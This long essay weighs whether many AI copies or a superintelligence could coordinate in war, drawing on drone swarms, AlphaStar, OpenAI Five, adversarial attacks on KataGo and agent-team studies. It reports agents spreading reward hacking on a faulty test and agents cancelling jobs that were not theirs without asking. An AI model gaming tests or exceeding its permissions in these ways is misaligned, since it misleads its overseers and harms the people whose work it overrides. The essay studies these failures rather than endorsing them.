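Large numbers of drones help an attacker only while they cost less than the defence against them. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* estimates that a Shahed costs $35,000 and carries 40 kilograms of explosives up to 2,000 kilometres. Sandboxx's *Russian suicide drone attacks increase by 303% in a year* puts a Patriot interceptor missile at about $4 million, about as much as 114 Shaheds. But if only 12.5% of the Shaheds hit their targets, each hit costs Russia $280,000 in drones. Interceptors that cost a few thousand dollars each could make such attacks much less attractive.

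The Pentagon reached a similar conclusion after an exercise in Florida that staged a Ukrainian-style drone attack. According to Small Wars Journal, the exercise showed that expensive missiles still work against individual threats but struggle against large numbers, so bases need several layers of defence, including cheap interceptor drones. Anti-aircraft guns are another cheap layer, as Shmuel argued in his exchange with Scharre.

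High-power microwave weapons could be more dangerous to swarms because one pulse can disable the electronics of every drone in the beam. The American company Epirus said in 2025 that its weapon had brought down 49 drones in a single activation, according to Vozpopuli. Such a weapon could stop almost all 50 drones in the saturation example at once, and more easily if they flew close together. But the figure is the manufacturer's claim about a trial, and an enemy would not arrange its drones to fit within the beam.

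These weapons must stop a drone in the time it takes to cross their range. China's Norinco claims an effective range of 3 kilometres for its Hurricane 3000. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 108 seconds to cover that distance, and one flying at 500 takes about 22. Suppose six groups of drones approach from different directions and the weapon needs five seconds to turn towards each group and disable it. It could stop all six groups of slow drones in 30 seconds, but only four groups of fast drones before the others arrived. Arquilla and Ronfeldt recommended this kind of attack, from every direction at once. The drones could carry it out by following a schedule, but drones that could detect the weapon and communicate with one another could also change direction when it turned.

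Armies are combining these defences. *China's state television airs rare footage of PLA anti-drone laser, microwave equipment* (Feng, 2026) describes a Chinese drill in which lasers and microwaves first disrupted a dense, low-flying swarm. Interceptor drones then attacked the drones that got through, and guns fired at the rest. The Pentagon has chosen four directed-energy weapons to test at American bases (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*).

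Defenders can use coordination as well. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) simulates defending drones that software assigns to attackers and reassigns as the attack develops. The defenders intercepted 99.9% of attackers over 5,000 runs without uncertainty. Over another 5,000 runs with uncertainty, they intercepted 85.6%, even though the software coordinated them equally well. The simulation counted an attacker as intercepted once a defender came within a set distance of it, so real interceptors that can miss at close range would do worse.

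### How much came from coordination

Most of the effect measured in combat comes from numbers. If Russia launched five times as many Shaheds and each became three times as likely to succeed, it would get about 15 times as many hits. The fivefold increase comes entirely from production. The threefold increase comes from flying higher and from saturating air defenses, which also requires numbers. Coordination contributed the timing and the routes, which human planners set before launch.

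Nobody has measured in combat how much drones gain by adjusting to one another. To measure this, an army would have to send equal groups of the same drones against the same defences, with the links between drones switched on in some attacks and off in others. Swarmer's groups of up to 25 could make such a comparison possible. Until an army does this, estimates depend on assumptions like those in the example above, where adjustment helped about as much as adding 80% more drones.

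A superintelligence might gain more than that, because it could also choose better targets, invent new ways to deceive the defence, and coordinate drones with artillery and ground robots. The lack of large swarms in Ukraine is not strong evidence against this, since the software is new and small drones have little computing power.

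## What superhuman play in strategy games shows

Researchers can use strategy games to measure how well an AI commands a whole army against skilled people, and they can repeat the fight as often as they like. Combat in Ukraine has not allowed such measurements. In 2018 and 2019, two programs beat professional players at complex video games, AlphaStar at StarCraft II and OpenAI Five at Dota 2.

StarCraft II resembles military command in several ways. Each player starts with a base and a few workers, gathers resources, and builds an army to destroy the opponent's buildings. Players see only what is near their own units, so they must send scouts and guess at the rest. They may control hundreds of units, and the game continues while they think. Resources spent on soldiers can't be spent on workers, who would gather more resources for soldiers later. *AlphaStar* (2019), in which the Google-owned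 laboratory DeepMind announced its program for playing the game, estimates that a player has about 10²⁶ legal actions at an average moment.

### How AlphaStar learned

In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar beat two StarCraft professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, winning all five games against each. It had trained for two weeks, during which each competing version of the program played up to 200 years of StarCraft.

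*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) describes the final version of AlphaStar. The program first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, which was enough to put it above 84% of ranked players. It then improved by playing against other AIs.

A program that trains only against its latest version can cycle through strategies without improving, because StarCraft strategies beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind therefore trained a league of twelve agents for 44 days. Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, were trained to beat every player in the league. The other nine, called exploiters, were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, even if the resulting strategies were easy for others to counter. DeepMind regularly saved copies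 of the agents as permanent opponents so that the main agents would not lose the ability to beat old strategies. By the end, the league had produced almost 900 players.

DeepMind limited the final version to roughly human speed and vision. It could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, had to move a camera around the map to see details, and needed about a tenth of a second to act on what it saw. Playing anonymously online, it ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players in Europe.

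### Better decisions or faster control

Players call the management of the economy and the overall plan "macro", and the control of individual units "micro". Good micro can make a large difference. Imagine two groups of ten identical tanks, each of which fires once a second and survives until its tenth hit. One group spreads its fire evenly across the enemy tanks, while the other aims all its guns at one tank at a time. The second group destroys a tank every second and wins in ten seconds without losing a tank, because the 55 hits it takes are spread out at five or six per tank.

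After the matches against TLO and MaNa, people argued about whether AlphaStar had won by deciding better or by clicking faster. DeepMind credited better decisions. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found that in one game MaNa acted fastest early on, when he was switching back and forth between groups of units without giving them orders. AlphaStar acted fastest in battle, where nearly every action moved a unit or chose a target. Professionals typically peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat, measured over five seconds. AlphaStar peaked at nearly 500 or more in each of its five wins over MaNa, with perfect accuracy. *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a critic's figure of more than 1,000.

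Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won the matches because of its speed, though this is harder to prove than many critics thought. DeepMind itself added a note to its announcement saying that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of both human players. AlphaStar's average speeds are therefore weak evidence that its decisions made the difference.

The final version is better evidence of good decisions, since it beat nearly everyone under a much tighter limit. When Vinyals and colleagues raised the limit in a smaller experiment, the program got worse. They suggest it spent its training refining micro instead of learning a variety of strategies. Lowering the limit also made it worse, so fast control was still useful.

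The claim about AI copies corresponds to an advantage in micro, the control of individual units. Examples include a covering gun shifting its fire just as the assault arrives, or every vehicle in an attack leaving cover at the same moment. An army of human soldiers could also benefit from better macro if it had a brilliant general.

However, some of the value of micro comes from the game's rules. A StarCraft unit fights at full strength until its health runs out, so it helps to concentrate fire on one unit at a time. A single bullet may put a soldier out of action. If ten riflemen each have a 50% chance of stopping their target with one shot, they will stop five enemies on average if they shoot at ten different men, but at most one if they all shoot at the same man. The game is closer to real combat between armoured machines. In Ukraine, some of these survive 10 to 15 hits from small drones.

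### Five copies of one network

AlphaStar gave every order itself, so it resembles a central headquarters more than an army of copies. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing Dota 2, is closer to an army of copies. In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities. A game lasts about 45 minutes.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes how five copies of one neural network played as a team. Each copy had its own memory and an input identifying the hero it controlled. The network learned mostly by playing against itself, for 180 days spread over ten months. During training, it processed about 1 million frames per second, equivalent to roughly nine hours of play.

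The copies had to learn to help one another as well as themselves. They received rewards for winning and for useful steps along the way, such as collecting gold or destroying a tower. OpenAI shared these rewards with a formula that it called team spirit:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × its own earnings + τ × the team's average earnings

If one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn nothing, that hero keeps all 10 when τ is 0. When τ is 0.5, it gets 6 and each of the others gets 1. When τ is 1, all five get 2. OpenAI started τ at 0.3, so that each copy could more easily learn which of its own actions had worked, and raised it to 1, where each copy's reward depended only on the team's total.

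All five copies also received nearly the same data, about 16,000 values each at a time, because the game shows every player on a team whatever any teammate can see. The main differences were details such as each unit's distance from the copy's own hero.

The copies seem to have formed joint plans. OpenAI trained an extra part of the network to predict whether each hero would soon help destroy a particular enemy building. In several attacks during a match against the world champions, it predicted that all five heroes would take part, and they did. In others, it left out one or two heroes, who were busy elsewhere.

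OpenAI Five won that match, against Team OG in April 2019, by two games to none. It then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4% of them. Opponents abandoned many of those games early, but it still won 99.0% of the rest. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, only slightly faster than a typical person's time of about 250, so reflexes probably explain little of its success. It did have the advantage of seeing all the available data at once, whereas people have to click around the screen for some of it.

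A second version, which OpenAI trained from scratch in two months, beat the first in more than 98% of games, so the best human team was far from perfect play. If the best armies are as far from perfect execution of the modern system, AI copies could gain much more than comparisons between human armies suggest. But a win rate does not measure fighting power, because a small advantage can grow over 45 minutes until it decides almost every game. Nobody knows how many extra heroes the weaker team would have needed to make the games even.

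OpenAI Five is good evidence that identical networks can cooperate very well when they have trained together, share their rewards and receive the same information. It doesn't show that they would do so under jamming. Dota 2 shares each player's view with the whole team, so the machine in the ditch would have immediately received the information about the ambush that it could not detect itself. OpenAI Five also doesn't show that being identical is enough to make copies cooperate, since its networks learned to do so over months of practice, which teams of language-model agents usually lack.

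### How opponents found weaknesses

In January 2019, MaNa played a rematch against a version of AlphaStar that had to use the camera and had trained for only a week. He repeatedly flew a transport to the edge of its base, and each time AlphaStar turned its army back to defend. MaNa used the time to build a stronger army and won. Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the short training explain the loss better than any flaw in the earlier versions. The final version played online under a false name, so its ranking does not show how it would do against people who could study it and try again.

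OpenAI let people play OpenAI Five online repeatedly over four days. Of the 3,193 teams that played, 29 beat it, winning 42 games in total, so at least one team won more than once. OpenAI Five rarely lost, but an enemy in war would have longer than four days to look for a weakness and could then exploit it everywhere.

The board game Go is the clearest example of how serious such a weakness can be. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The trained program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo even though it did not play Go well. In the best-known version of the attack, it gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring before KataGo detects the threat. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help, and the attack also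 worked on other superhuman Go programs that were not used in its training.

Defending against the attack has proved difficult. Wang and colleagues found that versions of KataGo trained against it were still vulnerable. In 2024, some of the same researchers tried more rounds of this training and a different type of neural network. These defences stopped some known attacks, but newly trained attackers still succeeded.

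Such a trick would probably work against every copy in an army, but the enemy would first have to find it. Wang's program found its trick by playing against KataGo itself. Without stolen software or a captured machine, an enemy would have to learn from real battles. A superintelligence might also notice that it kept losing in the same way and change its tactics. KataGo can't do this because it does not learn during a game and cannot reason about why its opponent is playing strangely.

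### Language models in real time

The language models of 2026 have far more knowledge than AlphaStar did, but they are much worse at playing StarCraft directly. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had them play one another at Brood War, an expansion of the original StarCraft, and none got beyond beginner level. The best, OpenAI's Astra, won all 18 of its games at one setting but took only about 13 actions a minute. Older models tended to play as if the game were turn-based, and the enemy destroyed them while they were thinking.

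*Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework for Efficient Decision Making in Real-Time Strategy Scenarios* (2026) attributes slow responses to the quantity of data, because a model that has to read about everything on the map gets a very long input. Speed is not the only problem. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) uses a text version of StarCraft II that removes micro and leaves only the high-level decisions, yet its title still describes LLMs as poor strategists. The paper also notes that no earlier agent of this kind had learned from its own games in a structured way.

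A slow but clever model can avoid the delay by writing a fast program beforehand. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave each model one hour to write a program that plays Brood War. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of its games against the three strongest human-written programs. Models that practised most against strong opponents tended to do best.

An hour is very little time compared with the 44 days AlphaStar trained on specialised hardware. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well a superintelligence could play if it had time to prepare. They are more useful as a warning about battles that do not go as expected. A machine could react to familiar situations with a fast program, but in a new one it might have to choose between a quick answer and a good one.

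### What the games leave out

Walsh, Menthe and colleagues at RAND compared games with real military decisions more systematically in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (2021). They scored ten games and ten command tasks on ten kinds of difficulty, from 0 (absent) to 4 (very marked). A typical game had two or three of the difficulties, while a typical command task had nine. The table compares StarCraft II with troop-leading procedures, the steps a small army unit's leader takes to prepare for a mission.

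| Difficulty | StarCraft II | Troop-leading procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Fast pace | 4 | 2 |
| Changing rules and conditions | 0 | 3 |
| Many possible situations and actions | 2 | 1 |
| Interdependent sub-problems | 3 | 1 |
| Lack of data to learn from | 0 | 4 |
| Noisy or cluttered observations | 1 | 3 |
| Actions with random results | 0 | 1 |
| Unclear goals | 0 | 0 |
| Missing information | 2 | 2 |
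| High stakes | 0 | 3 |

The scores are judgements, because the researchers rated the games themselves and interviewed officers about the command tasks. By these scores, StarCraft II is at least as hard as leading a small unit in pace, complexity and missing information, which are the usual reasons for comparing it with war. But it is much easier for a program to learn than small-unit command, because the rules stay the same, the data are clean and losing does no harm.

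Practice may have been AlphaStar's most important advantage. It could lose thousands of games to find one good idea, and its practice games followed exactly the same rules as the real ones. No army can simulate its next war exactly, because it does not know precisely how the enemy's weapons perform or what soldiers will do.

Game units also obey perfectly. They never misread an order, break down or get stuck in mud, and no enemy can jam the link between player and unit. AI copies might obey almost as well, but Ukraine's ground robots often lose their control signals. If each of a hundred vehicles had a 5% chance of failing to move on command, a plan that needed all of them would almost never work. The best plan for a real army would therefore leave more slack than the best plan in a game.

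Equal starts make games a fair test of skill, but they don't show how large a material disadvantage skill can overcome. AlphaStar and its opponents began each game with the same resources, so its record does not show whether it could win with half as many as its opponent. A real attacker may be outnumbered several times over or face an enemy with more factories.

These games also don't test whether an AI could do without the modern system. StarCraft II has almost no cover, and units under fire keep shooting at full effect. Massed units can cross open ground because the designers set weapon ranges and damage that allow it. A program that learns to win by charging in the open has adapted to those settings rather than to the lethality of real artillery.

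### From simulators to real aircraft

Military simulators represent weapons more realistically than strategy games do, but learning in them is harder. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020), AI agents trained in a simulator that the Pentagon uses and planned attacks on air defences. They learned to cooperate, with strike aircraft taking advantage of the jammers and decoys that accompanied them against a missile site. But the missions were highly simplified, and it was unclear how much computing power it would take to simulate dozens of aircraft and missile sites. There have been very few real missions of this kind to check the results against, and nearly all succeeded, so a program could learn little from them about failure.

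A faster simulator lets the AI practise more but leaves out more of the real world. If the simulator ignored radar clutter to run faster, for example, the AI would never learn to deal with it. Zhang and colleagues also found that small choices in what the simulator rewards could change the agents' behaviour drastically, often in unexpected ways.

In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) modified a tabletop game of ground combat in which people commanded American and Russian companies of at most a few dozen vehicles. The rules included jamming, and opponents could exploit the weaknesses of remotely operated vehicles more easily than those of autonomous or crewed ones. Players used robots as armed scouts and often as bait. Because the rules assumed what the AI could do, the game is better evidence of how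 commanders would use such machines than of how well the machines would fight.

Researchers have gone furthest from simulation to real machines in air combat. In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which AI programs flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another. The winner, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five dogfights to none. It had perfect information about the pilot's position, and it made head-on gun attacks that air force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision, which poses no danger in a simulation.

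AI programs first flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. By September 2023 they were using it to dogfight a crewed F-16 over California. The X-62A carried safety pilots, who did not have to take over during the fights. DARPA did not say who won. The programs needed a lot of work after leaving the simulator, and the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, but they went from first flights to dogfights in less than a year.

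A superintelligence could probably make such corrections much faster, though it would still have to fly the aircraft to find the simulator's errors. These dogfights tested control of a single aircraft against one opponent, so they are not evidence about coordination. Ground combat would also be harder to simulate accurately. Engineers can calculate airflow over a wing quite well, but whether a vehicle can climb out of a crater may depend on recent rain.

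## Whether many AI copies would coordinate well

Since 2025, researchers have measured how well language-model agents work in teams without the joint practice that OpenAI Five had. Very large teams have solved extremely hard problems, but much smaller ones have done badly at office tasks, sometimes even when every member ran on the same model and had the same goal.

### How agents divided the work on giant proofs

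On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set its agents to work on several famous open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff split the agents into groups whose members could message one another, and asked some groups for a proof and others for a disproof. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used another AI tool to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on.

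Eighty-eight hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents found that the speeds can become infinite. Another model took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. If 10,000 agents sent them all, each sent one about every 20 minutes on average. The project shows that agents can divide up an enormous search with fairly little communication. It is weaker evidence about split-second timing, or about whether copies can organise themselves, since people made several of the key decisions.

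In October, staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of agents that translated the classification of finite simple groups into Lean in 24 days. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The agents started from a blueprint of the whole proof, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The system split the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to a Chinese report, Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

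A project run by many AI agents can fail because they are poorly organised. Anthropic reports that its agents' first attempts at a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded in 11 days once they had a shared map showing which theorems depended on which. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that later reproduced the result, which took 30 hours according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is about nine times as fast, but the newer team had a better model and many more agents, so better coordination may explain only part of the gain.

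Mathematics suits large teams because a proof checker such as Lean rejects faulty steps before they spread. Every agent can permanently rely on a theorem once Lean accepts it. In combat, no equivalent check can certify that a ridge is clear of the enemy, and a report that was true at noon may be false five minutes later.

A search for a proof also needs only one success. If 100 groups each had an independent 5% chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one would succeed is over 99%, and the failures would waste only computing time. In combat, a platoon that fails to suppress a machine gun exposes the platoon beside it to fire.

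### When adding agents helps

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several types of team across 260 combinations of model, task and structure. On financial analysis, which splits into parts that agents can do at the same time, teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step constrained the next, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Agents that worked separately multiplied errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked their work.

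A ground attack includes both parallel and sequential tasks. Forty platoons can search forty woods at once, but clearing a lane, suppressing the defenders and crossing must happen one after another. Kim and colleagues' planning result probably overstates the problem for an army, because they gave teams and single agents the same total computing power, so each team member had less. An army would gain computing power with every machine it added.

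Larger teams can also spend too much effort talking. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026) reports that when a group grew from 10 agents to 20, most models finished more tasks in total but worked less efficiently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2%, apparently because agents struggled to handle all the requests in time. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that performance rises and then falls as identical agents join a team, while the amount of text used grows with the square of the number of agents. Both studies used models that are now old.

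Hierarchy reduces that burden. If 1,000 agents all talk to one another, they need 499,500 links. If each lead directs ten agents, and each higher lead directs ten leads, up to a single lead at the top, 1,110 links are enough. AI copies might therefore keep some of the levels of command that Scharre and Patel expected them to drop, because exchanging messages would still take substantial resources even if attending to them did not.

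### Jobs that nobody owns

Agents that run the same model and share a goal can still leave an important job undone. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a manager agent and eight coding agents, all running the same Claude model, built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The team had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the experiment measured which goal the team would sacrifice.

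More capable models were not reliably better at working in teams. Teams running Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and at most about 5 for the two weakest. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others.

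Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders who each wrote one part seldom tested the whole program, and when they noticed patients coming to harm, they were less likely than a lone agent to fix the problem. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, although the link was weaker in the news task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and able to change any part of it.

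Two platoons might each watch their own sector perfectly while neither watches the boundary between them. Human armies have this problem too, and deal with it by making one unit responsible for the boundary. The experiment doesn't show that AI copies would coordinate worse than soldiers, because it compared teams to a single agent that held the whole task in memory, which no army can do.

### Identical copies with different aims

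Users or commanders can give copies of one model different goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested AI agents acting for people who had to share a limited resource. Either one agent acted for everyone, or each person had a separate agent and the agents could message one another. The table gives Claude Opus 5's results as a percentage of the best achievable result.

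| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Clinic's appointment calendar | 84% | 71% |
| Queue for adding code to a project | 92% | 81% |

In the budget task, many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16. Agents running some other models cancelled or cut back jobs that weren't theirs without asking, several times per run.

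These agents had no common goal, so their task was harder than that of an army of copies serving one government. But an army also divides its aim into assignments, which can conflict, as Major Tho's did at Ap Bac. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents work well together when they can treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

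Shared priorities helped a great deal. In the code queue, teams reached 97% when they knew the release manager's order of priority and had a lead who told them which item to drop. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead. An army could give every copy the same priorities before a battle, though these might not cover unforeseen choices.

### Different information and different experience

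In some runs of the clinic task, each urgent patient's details arrived in one call, while in others they arrived in pieces over two to five calls. For GPT-5.6-sol, scattering the details cut the team's success rate from 92.8% to 56.9%. The success rate of the single agent, which heard every call, fell only from 96.8% to 92.6%.

However, in 57% of the Opus 5 teams' failures with patients whose details were scattered, the agent handling the case had every relevant fact and still didn't book the appointment. Firmer instructions, mainly a rule against sending urgent patients elsewhere, raised the teams' overall success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, which is higher than the single agent's rate without those instructions.

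Copies of an AI can also behave differently depending on what they have seen. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The rules forbade writing code just to pass the test. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated.

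In networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, though warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem in those networks. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the faulty test every time.

Rapid shared learning, one of the main advantages claimed for AI copies, could spread bad habits as well as good tactics. Suppose a machine glances at a wood, misses a gun there, and reports the wood as searched. If headquarters accepts the report, other machines might copy the shortcut before anyone finds the gun.

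Giving every copy the same information causes a different problem. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 16 agents each send one job to either of two servers. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two. When agents running GPT-6 Luna could see the previous round's traffic, all 16 chose A. The ten whose jobs weren't processed all switched to B, and the eight still waiting after that all went back to A. The agents took four rounds to finish work that a good split would have finished in two, and they finished sooner when they couldn't see the traffic.

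In a later test, agents in two of the models spread out their requests when each was given a different number, without being told what it was for. Copies of a superintelligence could easily agree on a rule based on such numbers, for example that machines one to six go to a newly found gap and the rest stay put. But if the enemy had destroyed three of the six and jamming kept the surviving machines from finding out, only half the intended force would arrive.

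### One deception against every copy

Suppose an army has 100 machines and a decoy fools each of them 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the decoy fools ten machines on average, with about a 0.2% chance of fooling 20 or more and a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of fooling all of them. If the machines are identical and see the decoy in the same way, it has a 10% chance of fooling all 100 and otherwise fools none. The average loss is ten machines in both cases, but the army with identical machines runs a much higher risk of losing all of them at once.

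Most real cases fall somewhere in between, because machines see a decoy from different angles. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a standard formula to measure how many independent opinions a team really has:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

If agents' answers have a correlation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, 100 agents are worth about nine independent ones, and adding more agents can't raise that above ten. In one test on hard multiple-choice questions, 30 copies of a small model debated each other, and their answers were no more varied than a single copy's. Asking many copies whether a tank is real may therefore add little if they all look at the same picture.

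An enemy can make this worse by choosing its deceptions. If each new type of decoy has an independent 10% chance of fooling the model, an enemy that tries seven types has a better than even chance of finding one that works, and one that tries 22 has a 90% chance. If the enemy captured a machine, it could test decoys on it in private, much as researchers found the trick that beats KataGo. It could then save a successful decoy for a major battle, because if it used the decoy on one machine at a time, the first machine fooled might warn the others.

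Using different models reduces the danger. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) finds that two different agents match or beat 16 identical ones across seven sets of tests. If the 100 machines were split evenly among four models, each with an independent 10% chance of being fooled, the decoy would fool at least a quarter of the army 34% of the time but all of it only once in 10,000. However, the machines would be less able to predict one another. Human armies also share errors because their officers learn the same doctrine, but soldiers are less alike than copies of a program.

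### Which faults a superintelligence would mend

Many of these failures seem specific to present systems. A few sentences of instruction fixed most of the clinic's problems, and one model already resists the cheating that spread through others. A superintelligence could presumably find such remedies itself. Greater capability has not been enough so far, as the sepsis results show, but those models had no team training comparable to OpenAI Five's.

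Dividing an actor into parts creates other difficulties. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares agent teams to networks of computers, in which each part has only local information, acts at the same time as the others, communicates by message and can fail. All four conditions would apply to a superintelligence's copies in the field. Engineers manage these problems with backups and voting, but voting takes time and messages. Voting also protects an army much better against one broken machine than against a decoy that fools every voter.

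If jamming cut the links between copies, they could still coordinate by following a procedure, priority order or numbering rule they had received before the battle. They could no longer consult a shared map of the situation or a lead that could see all of it.

A superintelligence's copies would also share fewer errors, partly because it could attack them in training to find their weaknesses. If that cut the chance that a new decoy worked from 10% to 0.1%, an enemy would need to try about 700 types, instead of seven, for an even chance of finding one that worked. A human army might never manage that many trials, but an equally capable AI with a captured copy might run them in a simulation, if it was accurate enough that the decoy would also work in the field.
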